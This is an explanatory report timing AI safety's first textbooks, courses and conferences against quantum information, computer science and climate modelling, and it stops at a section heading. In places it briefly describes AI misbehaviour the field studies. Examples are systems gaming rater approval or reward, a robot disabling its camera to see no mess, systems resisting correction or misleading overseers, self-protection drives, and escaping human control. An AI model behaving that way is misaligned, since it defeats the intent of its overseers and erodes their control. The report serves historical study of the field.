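# How long AI safety took to get its first textbooks, courses and conferences, compared with earlier fields

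## The four fields and the milestones being timed

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. It is a young field that has been acquiring textbooks, university courses and conferences, as most research fields eventually do. Quantum information, computer science and climate modelling did so earlier, and their dates give some idea of how long a new field can take. Whether AI safety looks quick or slow beside them depends on what counts as a textbook or a course, and on the starting year chosen for each field.

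### What the four fields study

AI safety began with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they train it towards something they can measure, such as the approval of human raters, and a system can learn to earn approval without doing the task. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how researchers later widened the field to include system safety (the study of how whole arrangements of people and machines fail) and the technical side of AI governance, partly in response to critics who thought it too centred on technology. The paper distinguishes AI safety from AI ethics, which grew out of an older tradition of studying what algorithms do to society. The border between the two is blurred, so anyone who counts a course on biased hiring software as AI safety may well date the first AI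 safety course earlier.

Quantum information is the study of information held in quantum systems, such as single atoms or particles of light. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both, and several qubits can be correlated in ways that no set of ordinary bits can match. Researchers study what computers, codes and communication channels could do with these properties that ordinary ones cannot. The field's founders reasoned about machines that nobody had built yet, as many AI safety researchers still do.

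Computer science studies which problems a machine can solve by following rules, how much time and memory the solutions take, and how to design the programs and hardware that carry them out. AI is one of its branches, and AI safety researchers took most of their publishing habits from computer science.

Climate modellers simulate the Earth's climate, mostly on computers. They start from the equations for the motion of air and water on a rotating sphere, add terms for sunlight, radiated heat and other sources of energy, divide the atmosphere and oceans into cells, and compute the state of each cell step by step through many simulated years. Simpler models treat little more than the balance between energy arriving from the Sun and energy leaving for space. Climate modelling is the closest of the three older fields to AI safety in one respect, which is that governments consult its researchers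 about a danger that is still partly in the future.

### Teaching newcomers

The six milestones are a field's first textbook, credit course, structured curriculum, workshop, standalone conference and archival journal. Textbooks, courses and curricula train people, while workshops, conferences and journals are where researchers meet and publish.

A textbook teaches newcomers a field in order, starting from the basics, unlike an anthology of papers, a research monograph for specialists or a popular book. Without one, students read scattered papers in whatever order their advisers suggest, and students in different departments may learn different names for the same idea. A textbook author decides which problems are central and which results a beginner can rely on. These decisions reach everyone who learns from the book, so a first textbook has more influence than its sales might suggest. The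 only check the book adds to the results is the author's judgement that they are settled enough to teach.

A credit course is one that a university lists and that counts towards a degree. Students earn marks for it, the lecturer can count it as part of the job, and it reaches people who would never have sought the subject out. It also shows some acceptance of the subject, because somebody in a department had to agree that the subject belonged in the degree. A compulsory course shows more acceptance than an optional seminar, which one keen lecturer can often get listed, because the department has decided that the subject matters for every student.

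Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, is a good example of how courses and textbooks depend on each other. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, describes its history, drawing on a 2013 book by Robert Baker. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics, though about a third offered one as an option. Baker argues that publishers issued no textbooks because, without required courses, there was no market for them. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required a course, and their teachers needed a book. The one available was *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, so generations of doctors learned to reason from its four principles (autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice) rather than from the medical profession's own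 code. In other fields, a good textbook can come first and make it easy for a lecturer to offer a course.

A structured curriculum is an ordered programme of readings or lectures, with scheduled group sessions, that people follow outside a degree. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses as an example. The organisers do not need a university's permission, so they can start quickly and revise the syllabus as the research changes. But participants earn no credit towards a degree, and no academic department vouches for what they learned.

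### Publishing and meeting

In most sciences, journals are the main place to publish research. Editors send each submission to other specialists, often ask for changes, and publish the final text as the permanent, citable version. This is called archival publication, and afterward the authors cannot publish the same work elsewhere. Universities treat a researcher's journal articles as the main evidence for hiring and promotion. A physicist or climate scientist who gives a conference talk is usually presenting results they plan to publish in a journal.

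Computer scientists publish mainly at standalone conferences, where other fields rely on journals. A standalone conference is a recurring meeting with its own name, call for papers and organisers, which no other conference hosts. In 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, explained this practice to universities. Its *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* warned that "publish" normally meant journals, while people in the field preferred conferences. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) restated the point for the CRA in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, which describes conferences with rigorous peer review as computing's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals". Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* commit the department to sending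 the 2025 document to the college's tenure committee, where colleagues from other disciplines have to assess a list of conference papers.

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and most AI safety papers now appear at its conferences. The three best known, all annual, are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers, authors submit an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text, which anonymous reviewers assess. The authors reply in writing, discussion follows, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of every paper it accepts. It also requires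 at least one author to register for the conference, and it can revoke a paper's published status if nobody presents it. Authors may post a draft online beforehand, but they may not send the same work to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it.

Machine learning conferences handle a large number of papers by the standards of other sciences. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. It accepted 5,355 papers, which it reports as 27.4 per cent of all valid submissions. Among the 13,763 papers that stayed in the process until a decision, the share was about 39 per cent. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

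Growth on this scale makes it harder to check results. ICLR's chairs ran software to find reviews that a language model had written, and they rejected papers outright for citing works that do not exist. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls the conference model unsustainable, estimates that AI faculty publish more than 4.5 papers per person a year, more than twice the rate in other parts of computing. These conferences do review papers, but hurriedly, so acceptance is not proof that a result is sound. The same is true of journals, though less often.

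Machine learning does have journals, including *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which review papers all year round. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers from these two journals and the *Annals of Statistics* for presentation at its 2026 conference, which suggests that the field's audience is at conferences.

A workshop is a one-day or half-day meeting inside a larger conference, usually without formal proceedings. ICML holds its workshops on the two days after the main programme. For NeurIPS, *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes an in-person day of seven to nine hours where people with a common interest can discuss unfinished work informally and form a community. Workshop papers there are non-archival, so a researcher can present an early idea, collect objections, and later submit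 an improved version to a main conference. However, hiring committees generally give workshop papers little weight, and reviewers examine them less closely.

Workshop places are competitive. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for 2026, and ICLR (2026) received 151 proposals, up from 122 the year before. Proposals for NeurIPS 2026 were due on 6 June and the workshops run from 11 to 13 December, so a successful group can go from proposal to meeting in about six months. Zamzmi and colleagues tell applicants that belonging to an existing series neither helps nor hurts, so organisers must compete again each year. The organisers of a standalone conference do not have to reapply, and they choose the papers, dates and scope, but they must find the money, reviewers and audience without a host.

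A field may lack its own conference or journal because its researchers can publish elsewhere. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 1,282 of the papers accepted in 2025 by the conferences in its sample, or 6.4 per cent, were about AI safety, and that most AI safety research appears at four machine-learning venues. AI safety researchers can therefore build an ordinary academic record through existing venues. Researchers have a stronger reason to found a conference or journal when no established one accepts their work.

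### Why people time these steps

Much of the interest comes from people who are deliberately building the field of AI safety. They recruit and train researchers and set up courses, events and fellowships to support them, which they call fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025, and adds that the AI industry is growing even faster, in both money and staff. People who pay for courses or conferences would therefore like to know whether the field is forming at a normal pace.

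Muehlhauser wrote his case studies of past fields for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving. He chose the fields partly because they resembled AI-risk research as it stood in mid-2016, and he concluded that the obvious ways to build a field, such as funding workshops, conferences and courses, often work. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment more systematically studied ten technology fields, including quantum computing, fusion power and AI itself. For each they recorded an origin year, when people first deliberately explored the technology, and an establishment year, when the field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and researchers without depending on a small group of people or funders.

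The year a field was established is the milestone funders care about, but it is hard to determine. Snodin says several years were often reasonable candidates. The pair usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, and the same person judged both when it was established and which favourable conditions were present, so one judgement may have influenced the other. A first textbook is a cruder sign of progress, but its year is printed on the title page, and two people who agree on what counts as a textbook can check each other's answer.

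Dates from older fields can show whether AI safety has formed slowly for a research field, but not whether it has formed fast enough for the systems it studies. That depends on how fast AI advances, so even a normal pace may be too slow.

### How to measure a lag

A milestone's lag is the number of years from the field's start date to that milestone. The start date is hard to choose because each of the four fields has more than one candidate. One is the first-idea date, the year someone first stated the field's central problem in print or in a lecture. Another is the take-off date, the year of the result or paper after which a research community formed around the problem.

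In an invented example, a physicist suggests in a 1950 lecture that engineers could store heat in a certain crystal. Hardly anyone follows it up until the field takes off in 1970, when a laboratory publishes a method that works and dozens of groups take up the subject. The first textbook comes out in 1980, a lag of 30 years from the first idea and 10 years from take-off. Researchers studying a rival material have their first idea in 1960, their take-off in 1962 and their first textbook also in 1980, for lags of 20 and 18 years. The crystal researchers are ten years slower than their rivals counting from the first idea, but eight years faster counting from take-off.

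Some comparisons don't depend on which start date is chosen. Moving a field's start date by five years changes all of its lags by five years, so the order of its first course and first textbook and the gap between them stay the same. A milestone that a field still lacks has only a minimum lag. If the crystal researchers had no journal in 2026, for example, that lag would be at least 56 years from take-off. Because the dates are whole years, each lag can be off by almost a year in either direction, so a difference of a year or two between fields is too small to mean much.

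## When each field began

A field's first-idea date depends on one person, whether or not anyone noticed the idea. It is close to the origin year that Snodin and Kinniment recorded for each of their ten technologies. The take-off date also depends on a community forming.

The definitions of the two dates leave room to pick years that favour a particular field, so the same two rules apply to all four fields. A paper that states the problem clearly counts as the first idea, even if it was forgotten and a later paper became famous. The take-off date is the year of the work that gave separate groups something to do, even if most people joined the field years later.

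### Computer science and climate modelling

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing published "On Computable Numbers". He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He argued that it could do any calculation a person can do by following rules, and proved that it cannot solve certain problems. Computer scientists still sort problems by whether such a machine can solve them, so 1936 is a good first-idea date, even though Turing was trying to settle a question in mathematical logic. Charles Babbage had designed a programmable mechanical computer a century earlier, but he did not work out what it could never do.

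A 1945 report on a computer that had not yet been built drew people into computing. *The Birth of Quantum Computing*, a history that begins with older machines, describes the report's origin. In August 1944 an army lieutenant, Herman Goldstine, met the mathematician John von Neumann by chance at a railway station. He told von Neumann about ENIAC, an electronic machine that a group at the University of Pennsylvania was building to compute artillery tables, and von Neumann joined the group. Goldstine later typed up the group's notes on a successor, EDVAC, and the report went out with only von Neumann's name on the cover. The EDVAC design held the program in the same memory as the data, so an operator could change the machine's task by loading new instructions.

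The take-off date for computing is 1945, because later builders followed that year's EDVAC plan. ENIAC's public unveiling in February 1946 showed that electronic calculation worked at great speed, but its operators had to move cables and switches to set up each new problem. Choosing ENIAC instead would move the date by one year, too little to matter when measuring lags. British codebreakers had fast machines running during the war, but the government kept them secret for decades, so a community could not form around them.

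The first idea in climate modelling is harder to date. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, which divided the atmosphere into cells and used the equations of motion to work out how each would change. He tested the method by hand on one day's weather over central Europe and got a pressure change of 145 hectopascals in six hours, when the real pressure had hardly moved. The method was sound, though, and modellers still use it in a far more refined form.

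This report dates climate modelling from 1922, when Richardson set out how to simulate the atmosphere cell by cell, the method that distinguishes climate modellers from other climate scientists. The choice is close, because Richardson wanted to forecast weather, which depends on the exact state of the air today, whereas a climate model has to get the averages right over many years. The alternative is 1896, when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand how far a change in the air's carbon dioxide would warm or cool the Earth. Governments now put that question to climate modellers, but other climate scientists ask it too. For someone who cares more about the question than the method, 1896 is the better date.

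The next candidate is 1950, when Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and von Neumann computed 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC. They made Richardson's method practical, but only for weather. Norman Phillips applied it to climate in a 1956 paper. He started with a simplified two-layer atmosphere that had no weather, heated one side, cooled the other, and ran the equations for about a month of simulated time. A jet stream and travelling weather systems much like the real ones appeared, although he had put in no observed winds. Over the next decade, several American groups built their own models of the atmosphere's circulation.

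The take-off date is 1956, although the best-known early result came later. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a model of a single column of air, in which doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by a little over 2 °C. Their paper connected modelling to the danger that later made the field important, which is a reason to date the take-off from it. But the community already existed by then, since Manabe belonged to one of the groups that had taken up circulation modelling after Phillips's experiment.

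### Quantum information

The earliest candidate for the start of quantum information is 1973, when Alexander Holevo proved a limit on quantum messages. A receiver who measures *n* qubits can recover at most *n* ordinary bits, even though describing the qubits' state can take vastly more numbers than that. Stephen Wiesner had thought about quantum codes earlier, but his paper "Conjugate Coding" was not published until 1983.

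Holevo dealt with communication rather than computers, so a historian of quantum computing alone might choose a different starting point. There are several candidates within a few years of one another. According to *The Birth of Quantum Computing*, R. P. Poplavskii wrote in Russian in 1975 that a quantum calculation for one molecule of methane would need 10<sup>42</sup> grid points, far more than any ordinary computer could handle. Yuri Manin called for a theory of quantum automata in 1980, also in Russian. In the same year the American physicist Paul Benioff published a model of a Turing machine that ran on quantum mechanics, though he did not argue that it would outperform an ordinary one.

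Most histories date the start of quantum computing to May 1981. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had decided the year before to hold a meeting on physics and computing at Endicott House, the university's conference centre outside Boston. He persuaded Richard Feynman to give the main talk, hoping that a famous physicist would attract others, and IBM agreed to co-sponsor. Feynman at first refused to talk about computing, arguing that physics is about chance and engineers build computers to be predictable. At the meeting he announced that he had changed his mind.

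Feynman asked what kind of computer could simulate physics. An ordinary computer has to keep track of every possible combination of the particles' states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of particles. Ten particles with two states each need about a thousand numbers, and fifty need about 10<sup>15</sup>. Feynman proposed building the computer from quantum parts, so that it would obey the same equations as the system it simulated and avoid this exponential growth.

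*The Birth of Quantum Computing* calls the meeting the field's proper birthplace. Charles Bennett, an IBM physicist who attended and took the group photograph, is a little more cautious in *Celebrating the 40-year anniversary of the Physics of Computation Conference* (2021). He recalls that few of the fifty or so participants thought they were making history, and that none worked on the subject as a day job. The meeting, he writes, now serves as "an anchor point" for people looking for a history and legitimacy for the field. His caution is more notable because he was writing for IBM as it prepared an anniversary conference.

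By the definitions used here, 1981 marks neither the first idea of quantum computing nor the start of its research community. Poplavskii and Manin had already seen that ordinary computers could not keep up with quantum systems, and they count even though they lacked influence in the West. A community did not form in the years just after 1981 either. David Deutsch's 1985 description of a universal quantum computer made the idea respectable in physics. But in 1992 the chair of a workshop in Dallas called that meeting "long overdue", because the first major conference on the physics of computation had taken place at MIT more than ten years earlier.

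In June 1994, two years after Dallas, Peter Shor of Bell Labs published a technical report showing that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Much of the world's encryption relied on this being impractical, so governments now had a reason to care. By August the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had held a meeting on quantum computing, and by July 1995 its physicists had a working two-qubit circuit. Bennett, too, describes the conversations before 1994 as perhaps still "shower musings". The take-off date is therefore 1994, and the first-idea date is 1973 because the field covers communication as well as computing.

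### AI safety

AI safety could also be dated to 1951, when Turing said in a lecture that thinking machines would probably outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. But he didn't say what problem people would have to solve to avoid this. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the alignment problem in almost its modern form in *Science* in 1960. He warned that if people hand a task to a machine that works too fast for them to interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want.

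One of the examples in Wiener's article was a draughts-playing program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that year, but no body of research followed. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good added a second idea. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This report dates the first idea to 1960 because its definition of AI safety covers more than superhuman machines. If the definition covered only those, the date would be 1965.

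There are four candidate dates for AI safety's take-off. One is 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They first aimed to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but turned to its dangers within a few years. The institute was almost alone in its work for a long time, so its founding marks the start of the first organisation rather than of a community.

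In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. This is still a standard argument, and "AGI Safety Literature Review", a 2018 survey by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, cites Omohundro as a source for it. But the argument was about systems that nobody could build, and a machine-learning researcher who agreed with it would not have known what experiment to run.

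The same is largely true of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), though far more people read it. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that a system could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a worthless goal, and that giving it the right goal would be much harder than it looked. The case for dating the field to 2014 is that the book made the subject respectable and research picked up soon afterwards. Everitt and colleagues say the field had grown significantly since a survey published in 2014.

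"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, came out in June 2016. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going round it is slower, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess to clean. The paper sorted such accidents into five problems and proposed experiments on each that researchers could run with existing systems. Everitt and colleagues describe this and several other agendas of 2016 and 2017 as attempts to bring "lofty" problems about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of tasks, down to machine learning. This report dates the field's take-off to 2016 because, of the four candidates, this paper is the one that gave separate groups something to do.

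### Dating a field by counting its papers

All the dates so far depend on somebody's judgement about which works mattered. A third method is to count a field's publications or authors and look for the point where the numbers begin to rise.

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, applied it to 1.46 million papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or alongside formal publication. Authors tag each paper by subject, and the tags gave 175 fields. Because the whole site was growing, the researchers measured each field's share of the year's papers. They found that the shares tend to rise quickly and decline slowly, along a curve known as the Gumbel distribution:

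$$G(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{-(t-\alpha)/\beta}\,e^{-e^{-(t-\alpha)/\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the value of *t* at which the share peaks, and β sets how spread out the rise and fall are. Singh and colleagues divide the curve into stages, and the early "creation" stage ends when 2.5 per cent of the area under the curve has accumulated, at *t* = α − 1.3β. The end of this stage is a reasonable definition of take-off. A field that peaks 20 years after its first paper, with a β of 6, would leave the creation stage after about 12 years.

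The calculation requires a field to have already peaked. The researchers kept only fields with at least ten years of papers, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of it, which left 72 of 175. AI safety would not qualify because its share is still rising. ArXiv opened in 1991, too late to show the start of the three older fields, and its subject list had no tag for AI safety in the years the study covered.

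Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, instead counted authors and modeled an idea as an infection. Scientists who might take up the idea are susceptible, those who have met it but not yet published on it are exposed, those who publish on it are infected and can pass it on, and those who have moved to other subjects have recovered. The researchers fitted this model to six fields, including quantum computing. In that field, they estimated that each new author passed the idea on to about 3.2 others, after an apprenticeship of roughly two and a half years.

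The data from Bettencourt and colleagues support 1994 fairly well as the start of quantum computing. The field stayed small for more than twenty years and then began to grow quickly in the mid-1990s. Until 1994 or 1995, twice as many new authors in a year meant twice as many new papers. After that, twice as many new authors meant about 2.6 times as many papers, which suggests that newcomers were finding more to do. But their model of the field's growth fitted best when the pool of possible recruits began to grow in 1990, before Shor's result. They allow that other versions of the model might fit as well, so the evidence for an earlier start is weak. Still, Shor's result may have sped up growth that had already begun.

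Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, linked any two scientists who had written a paper together. In a young field the links form scattered clusters. At some point most of the clusters join up, so that a chain of co-authors connects nearly everyone, and Bettencourt and Kaiser take this as a sign that a distinct field exists. Quantum computing reached this point at 171 authors, string theory at 915 and sustainability science at 6,285, so the number of authors alone cannot show whether a group of researchers has become a field.

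Counting is a more basic problem for AI safety because much of the early work appeared on discussion sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum rather than in journals or at conferences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, analysed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found growth since 2016. They left out the forums, which they warn are central platforms for some of the people involved. Riedel and Deibel compiled a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, but aimed at full coverage only for conventionally formatted work from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a strong safety focus, which came to about 360 items. They collected about 570 more from earlier years, blog posts and other sources without claiming to be complete. Citation searches have the same gap, as *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* acknowledges.

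The vocabulary has also changed. In the 2000s Yudkowsky and others wrote about "Friendly AI", so a search for "AI safety" would miss their work, as it would miss Wiener's.

Different counts of AI safety papers point to different years. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviewed 85 papers in full and found that publishing began in earnest around 2015. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a group that tracks research worldwide, reports an especially big jump in 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 954 in 2026 at the venues it tracks. By that count, the field barely existed in 2019, three years after "Concrete Problems".

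Counting people avoids the problem of forums and suggests a later date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations and estimates their staff. It shows that technical AI safety grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and has grown rapidly since. Even its early figures are too high, because the model counts each organisation's present staff from the year it was founded. Its total for 2015 was about 50 people, but a reader who was around at the time guessed at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too many.

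### Is 2016 a start or a new label?

| Field | First-idea date | Take-off date |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1960 (Wiener) | 2016 ("Concrete Problems in AI Safety") |
| Quantum information | 1973 (Holevo) | 1994 (Shor) |
| Computer science | 1936 (Turing) | 1945 (EDVAC report) |
| Climate modelling | 1922 (Richardson) | 1956 (Phillips) |

The most doubtful start date is 2016, because "Concrete Problems" may only have given old work a new name. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a natural extension of the way engineers have long made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They argue that research on keeping a learning system within limits resembles control theory, and that research on making it robust resembles reliability engineering. The largest group of papers in their review is about noise and outliers in data, which statisticians worried about long before 2016.

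Some of this continuity comes from the way they searched. They looked for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", which was bound to turn up a lot of ordinary work on robustness, though they then dropped papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI. The main point still stands, because at least two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems", exploring without causing damage and coping with unfamiliar data, already had a literature in machine learning. The others owed a lot to the people who had been writing about AGI.

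After 2016, some people carried on with the same work under a new label, but new people also joined the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that an organisation or funder from the established safety community backed 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 in 2026. Some of the newcomers may be robustness researchers who adopted a fashionable term, and counting papers doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Job numbers are better evidence. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 300 technical safety staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, and most of those posts are in teams that exist to do this work.

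A field can take off without new ideas. The EDVAC report described a design that the Pennsylvania group had already largely worked out, and it mattered because other people could build from it. "Concrete Problems" similarly brought together worries and techniques that had been scattered across philosophy, online forums and machine learning. Its publication is therefore a fair date for the field's take-off but a poor one for its first ideas.

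The more serious alternative is a later date of about 2020, if take-off is when the numbers climb. That would shorten every AI safety lag counted from take-off by four years. However, by 2018 Everitt and colleagues could already compare research agendas from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, which suggests that the field had taken off before 2020.

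## First textbooks

To count as a field's textbook, a book has to teach newcomers, start from the basics and build on them, and cover the field's main problems rather than one method. Authors and publishers usually say who a book is for, and exercises are a good sign that it was written for students. A book whose chapters make sense in any order is probably a collection. Coverage is the hardest to judge because fields grow and no book covers everything, so the fairest comparison is with the field as it stood when the book came out.

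A field's strict date is the year of the earliest book that meets all three conditions. Its lenient date is the year of the earliest text that teaches its material in order, even if that text covers only part of the field, belongs to a closely related field, or circulated as reports rather than as a book. Each text is dated to the year its full contents first became publicly available. For older books that is the year of printing, but authors now often post a book online before the publisher prints it.

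### Early candidates in AI safety

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought many people into the field, but he wrote it to argue a case to general readers, not to teach a course. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers AI safety in a chapter shared with philosophy and ethics.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, collects 28 chapters by more than forty contributors. The first eleven are mostly pieces that specialists already knew, such as Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", and the rest are new. They range from opinion essays to formal algorithms. According to the blurb, readers can take the chapters in any order or skip some and still follow the book, which suits an anthology but means the book isn't a textbook. One academic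 reviewer recommended it to specialists.

The blurb also calls it the first edited volume on building safe and secure advanced AI. Two years earlier, the publisher of *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a set of conference papers with some additions, had called that book the first volume of collected chapters on the risks of AI. Publishers often call their books the first of something, so such claims are weak evidence for a date.

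Kush Varshney of IBM Research wrote *Trustworthy Machine Learning* to teach project managers and data scientists in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, and he warns them to expect a little mathematics. He published the book himself in 2022, according to ACM ByteCast, a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, and he offers a free electronic version. He begins by arguing that accuracy is not enough. A model that predicts accurately who will repay a loan may still be unfair to some applicants, fail when the economy changes, or give its users no idea how it reached an answer. Each chapter works through a fictional version of a different project he had worked on, in areas such as lending, health care and staffing.

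Varshney's book covers the decision-making software that banks and hospitals already use. AI safety researchers worry about some of the same failures, but also about much more capable systems that might resist correction or mislead the people in charge. The book therefore belongs to a neighbouring field, and a lenient count that includes it dates AI safety's first textbook to 2022.

Xiaowei Huang, Jin and Ruan, in *Machine Learning Safety*, came closer to the field's name the following year. They start with simple models, move on to deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and then explain how to find and repair weaknesses. Most of the weaknesses are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The authors teach students to attack a model in order to find such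 inputs, to train it on them so that it resists them, and to verify that none exist within some range. For a classifier *f*, an input *x* and a maximum size of change ε, verification means proving that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

Such a proof guarantees the model's answer for one input and for changes to that input up to a fixed size, so it does not show that the model is safe in general.

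Lecturers clearly meant the book for students, since it was the set textbook for the University of Liverpool's *COMP219* (2022), a module in advanced AI, before it went on sale. But the book is mainly about robustness, one branch of AI safety. A student could finish it without learning how a system might acquire goals its designers never intended, or why researchers find it hard to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

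### The first general textbooks

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote the first textbook to cover AI safety as a whole, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. In it, he explains that understanding AI risk takes knowledge from several disciplines that no one had yet combined in a single text. The Center's announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), invited people to read the full text free online and to apply by the end of May for an online course based on it.

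He assumes no background in AI or philosophy and uses few formulas. The publisher recommends the book to advanced undergraduates and postgraduates, and the book's website has slides, quizzes and discussion questions for teachers. The first chapter divides catastrophic risks into four groups: malicious use, races between companies or states, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. The second explains how modern AI works. The next three chapters cover safety, and the three after that cover which goals to give AI systems, why groups fail to cooperate, and how companies and governments might regulate the technology.

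Much of this material comes from older disciplines. In the chapter on safety engineering, for example, Hendrycks teaches the Swiss cheese model, which an engineer would recognise from work on aircraft and hospitals. In this model, an organisation protects itself with several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. He wants readers to replace vague intuitions about AI with models that other fields have already tried.

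This leaves Hendrycks less room for research on AI itself. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* has 494 pages of chapters, and the chapter on the safety of individual systems, which includes the material on alignment, takes up 61 of them. He spends about 23 pages on the prisoner's dilemma and its repeated version, a standard puzzle about cooperation, and about five on ways of looking inside a neural network. He leaves out many present harms, including misinformation and breaches of privacy, because others have covered them, and he says the book is not a definitive guide.

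Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, called Hendrycks's book the most comprehensive exposition of "the case that AI raises catastrophic risks" and recommended it even to people who disagree with some of the arguments. This is odd praise for a textbook, since students usually expect one to report what specialists agree on, but every author of a first textbook has to decide what matters. Hendrycks teaches newcomers about the whole field in a sensible order, and his book meets the strict conditions, though it is stronger on breadth than on technical depth.

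The *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), offers more of that depth. It begins with what AI can do, what could go wrong and what people could do about it. It then covers governance, followed by five technical chapters on how to test a system for dangerous abilities, how to specify what it should do, why it may learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended, how to supervise work that people cannot easily check, and how to study a system's inner workings. The whole book is more than 600 pages long.

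Markov Grey, the main author, and his colleagues gave their reasons in an application on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. They wrote that most AI safety courses gave students lists of links to blog posts and papers. Each link assumed knowledge that a beginner lacked, so the student had to follow further links to understand it. Writers also used several names for nearly the same thing. A student might meet "specification gaming", "reward hacking", "reward misspecification" and "proxy gaming" in four readings before realising that all of them concern systems that do well on a measure without doing what people wanted. Grey and his colleagues wanted a single text that would prepare a technical student to go straight into research.

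They reported that 90 per cent of participants at one series of training camps preferred their draft to the existing reading list. Applicants for funding choose flattering figures, and Segerie had taught at those camps, so this one is weak evidence of how well anyone learned. The complaint about scattered readings is more credible because Hendrycks makes it too.

In a later application on Manifund, the team wrote that their book gives whole chapters to subjects that Hendrycks's book covers in part of one, and the two tables of contents support this. Their original plan also had a chapter on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal reasoner would believe and do. That chapter is not among the book's nine, and Hendrycks's book has no such chapter either, so a newcomer who relied on these two books would learn little about the work that occupied MIRI for years.

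Donors supported both books. Open Philanthropy and a smaller grant through Manifund funded the *Atlas*, and Open Philanthropy has also given the Center for AI Safety large general grants. In bioethics, according to Baker, publishers waited until medical schools required courses. In AI safety, a few donors paid people to write textbooks before there was much of a market, and the books might well have come later without that money.

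### Printing delays and ageing

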